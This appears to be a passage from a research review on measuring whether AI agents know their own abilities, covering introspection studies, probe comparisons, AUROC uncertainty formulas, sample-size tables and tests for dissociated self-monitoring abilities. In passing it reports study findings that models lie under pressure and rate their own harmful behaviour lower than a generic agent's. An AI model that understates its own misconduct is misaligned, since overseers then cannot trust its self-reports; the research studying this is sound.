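An agent that beats the difficulty baseline may still know only what an outsider could work out. To test whether a model knows more about itself than that, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model in *Looking Inward* to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the behaviour of the first. Both learned from the same number of examples. The questions concerned simple properties of an answer, such as its second character or whether a number would be even. Llama 3.1 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o was the stronger model.

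The advantage did not extend to tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. Coding tasks usually take many steps, so there is little reason to assume an agent has the same advantage there.

Later studies disagree about whether models have special knowledge of their own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did. A model may also predict itself well only because it resembles itself more than any other model does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study that found no further advantage after allowing for this similarity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families did, although similarity might account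 for this result too.

Agreement between models may have hidden a small advantage in predicting a model's correctness from its own activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own activations or another model's. Overall, the other model's activations worked about as well. But the two models were right or wrong together on 75 to 80% of questions, so signs that one would fail were usually signs that the other would too. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions and no better for maths.

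Restricting the test to disagreements puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because its own chance of success is then a misleading guide to the other model's. The 5% therefore probably overstates the advantage, though some of the information seems to be specific to each model. The comparison used probes, so it doesn't show that a model can report the information.

Evaluators also have to decide how much information and reasoning to allow the outside model. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection has to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. On this view, the outside model should get the same task description as the agent and be allowed the same amount of reasoning. An outside model that could run the agent ten times would probably predict it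 better than the agent could, but it would use much more computation.

A simpler control is to ask the model about AI agents in general as well as about itself. When Blandfort and Pawar showed 12 models the exact test items, the models' predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. These questions were mostly about conduct, such as lying under pressure, but the control is easy to apply to success at a task. An evaluator can ask an agent about its own chances and about those of a capable coding agent in general. If both answers predict the agent's results equally well, they are not evidence of self-knowledge, though they may still be useful for choosing tasks.

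Even if the agent clearly predicted better than outsiders, that would not show how it makes its predictions. Singh and colleagues note that Binder's models may have internally simulated their answers and then identified the property they were asked about. This would give them information an outsider lacks, without any separate process for monitoring their own state.

### Reporting bias and discrimination separately

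Asking a model about itself can raise or lower its estimates without making them more informative. Blandfort and Pawar found that models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 points lower than a generic agent's, but were no better at predicting which situations would produce it. A single combined score would not separate these two results. Evaluators should therefore publish both the average overconfidence and the AUROC, each with its interval, for every step that produces a probability.

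Overconfidence should also be measured separately by task difficulty, because the same agent can be too confident on hard tasks and too modest on easy ones. The tasks should range from some that the agent nearly always passes to some that it nearly always fails, with plenty in between. Tasks at the extremes test whether the agent has any sense of its limits. Those in between produce both passes and failures, which are needed for comparing attempts at the same task.

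The AUROC can also depend on how good the agent is at the task. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this influence for questions with two possible answers. It calculates the ability a model with ideal self-monitoring would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence, and compares that with the tested model's actual ability. If a much less able model could have produced the same pattern, the tested model is making poor use of the information it has. The method can't score advance estimates, because it requires an answer before each confidence rating, and it doesn't apply directly to code patches, because writing one isn't a choice between two options.

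### How many tasks the evaluation needs

The usual way to work out the uncertainty of an AUROC comes from Hanley and McNeil. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. If A is the AUROC, n is the number of passes and R is the number of failures per pass, then approximately:

V = (A/(2 − A) − A²)/R + 2A²/(1 + A) − A²

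standard error = √(V/n)

For example, if an agent passes 27 of 100 tasks and has an AUROC of 0.62, then R is 73/27, or 2.70, and V = 0.024 + 0.090 = 0.114. The standard error is √(0.114/27) = 0.065. The 95% interval for the true AUROC extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.13, on either side of 0.62, from 0.49 to 0.75.

Comparing two AUROCs takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of passes has to be:

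n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁ + V₂ − 2r√(V₁V₂)) / (A₁ − A₂)²

The correlation r is zero if the two AUROCs come from independent sets of tasks. Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs for GPT of 0.62 before the task and 0.58 after it. With these values as A₁ and A₂, V₁ is 0.114 and V₂ is 0.116, and the formula gives 7.84 × 0.230 / 0.0016, or about 1,130 passes. At a pass rate of 27%, that takes about 4,180 tasks in each set.

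Using the same tasks for both estimates reduces the number, because an unusual selection of tasks then tends to push both AUROCs in the same direction. The pass rate matters as well:

| Pass rate | Uncertainty with 100 tasks (AUROC 0.62) | Tasks per set, independent sets | Same tasks, r = 0.5 | Same tasks, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±0.19 | 9,560 | 4,780 | 1,910 |
| 27% | ±0.13 | 4,180 | 2,090 | 840 |
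| 50% | ±0.11 | 3,110 | 1,550 | 620 |

The repaired version of SWE-bench Pro has 642 tasks. At a pass rate of 27% and a correlation of 0.5, 642 tasks would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.07 but not one of 0.04.

Repeated attempts can't replace new tasks in this calculation, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore treat each combination of model and task as one unit when they calculate their intervals. Repeated attempts do help with comparisons within a task. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and 40 tasks have mixed results. If each of those 40 has five passes and five failures, their method gives an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of about 0.59. If each has one pass and nine failures, the AUROC would have to be about 0.64 for the same chance of detection.

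Whether a small difference is worth detecting depends on what the estimates are for. Riesthuis, Otgaar and Bücken (2025), in *Ready to ROC?*, recommend deciding in advance what smallest difference would matter in practice. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to see when it would help to stop an attempt that looked likely to fail. Stopping early helped only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early predictors scored 0.50 to 0.55. Both 0.58 and 0.62 are too low for that purpose, and an evaluator could show this with a few hundred tasks.

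### What would count as a dissociation

Suppose an agent's advance estimates have an AUROC of 0.75 and its error reports only 0.55. The agent may be able to predict failure but not notice it. But its mistakes may also have been harder to spot than the hard tasks were, in which case the difference in scores reflects the tests more than the agent.

Unreliable tests cause a similar problem when evaluators look for separate abilities by correlating scores across many agents. A test's reliability is the correlation between scores when the same agents take it twice. Random error lowers the correlation between two tests:

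observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities were perfectly correlated but their tests had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the scores would correlate at only 0.57. Evaluators should therefore give each test at least twice before interpreting a weak correlation.

To claim that an agent has lost one ability and kept another, an evaluator also needs evidence that the second is intact, not just the absence of a significant decline. Riesthuis and colleagues describe using equivalence tests for this, which check whether the whole confidence interval lies within a margin too small to matter. With a margin of 0.05, a pass rate of 27% and a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator would need about 1,450 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that an AUROC had not changed.

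A double dissociation is stronger evidence because it compares two models on each test, so the tests don't have to be equally hard:

| | Advance estimates (AUROC) | Error reports (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Model Y | 0.55 | 0.75 |

A single general ability can't easily explain why Model X is better on one test and Model Y on the other. If error reports were just the harder test, Model Y should struggle with them too. Differences this large are also much easier to detect. If each test gave one score per task and the pass rate was 27%, about 200 tasks per model would give an 80% chance of detecting both differences.

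Both scores have to measure discrimination, though. Cacioli argues, mainly from the results of individual models, that a model can be good at judging itself before answering but bad at it afterwards, or the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best at withdrawing wrong answers but hardly ever asked for a hint or declined a question. Gemma 27B was much worse at withdrawing wrong answers but answered only 36.1% of questions directly. The share of questions answered directly measures caution rather than foresight, so these results don't establish a double dissociation. Gemma might have asked for hints on easy and hard questions alike. A better measure would be how much more often each model answered directly when it would have been right than when it would have been wrong.

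Two models can differ in many ways besides self-knowledge, so a cleaner comparison would start from one model. Evaluators could train one copy to estimate its performance accurately in advance and another to report its mistakes, then test both copies on both tasks. If each copy improved only on the task it had practised, the two abilities would be at least partly separable. Improvement by both copies on both tasks would show that the training had transferred. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model's descriptions of itself were partly out of date. Evaluators would therefore have to measure the pass rates again after training.

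Even one agent that reports its mistakes accurately but gives general self-ratings unrelated to its results would challenge the order of Crosson's pyramid. The self-ratings would have to be reliable, and the agent's pass rates would have to differ enough between types of task to be worth predicting.

Even a double dissociation would not prove that a model contains two separate monitoring systems. A single monitoring system could produce the same pattern if Model X extracted more information from task descriptions and Model Y extracted more from test output. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to alter the activations involved in one ability and check whether the other remained intact.
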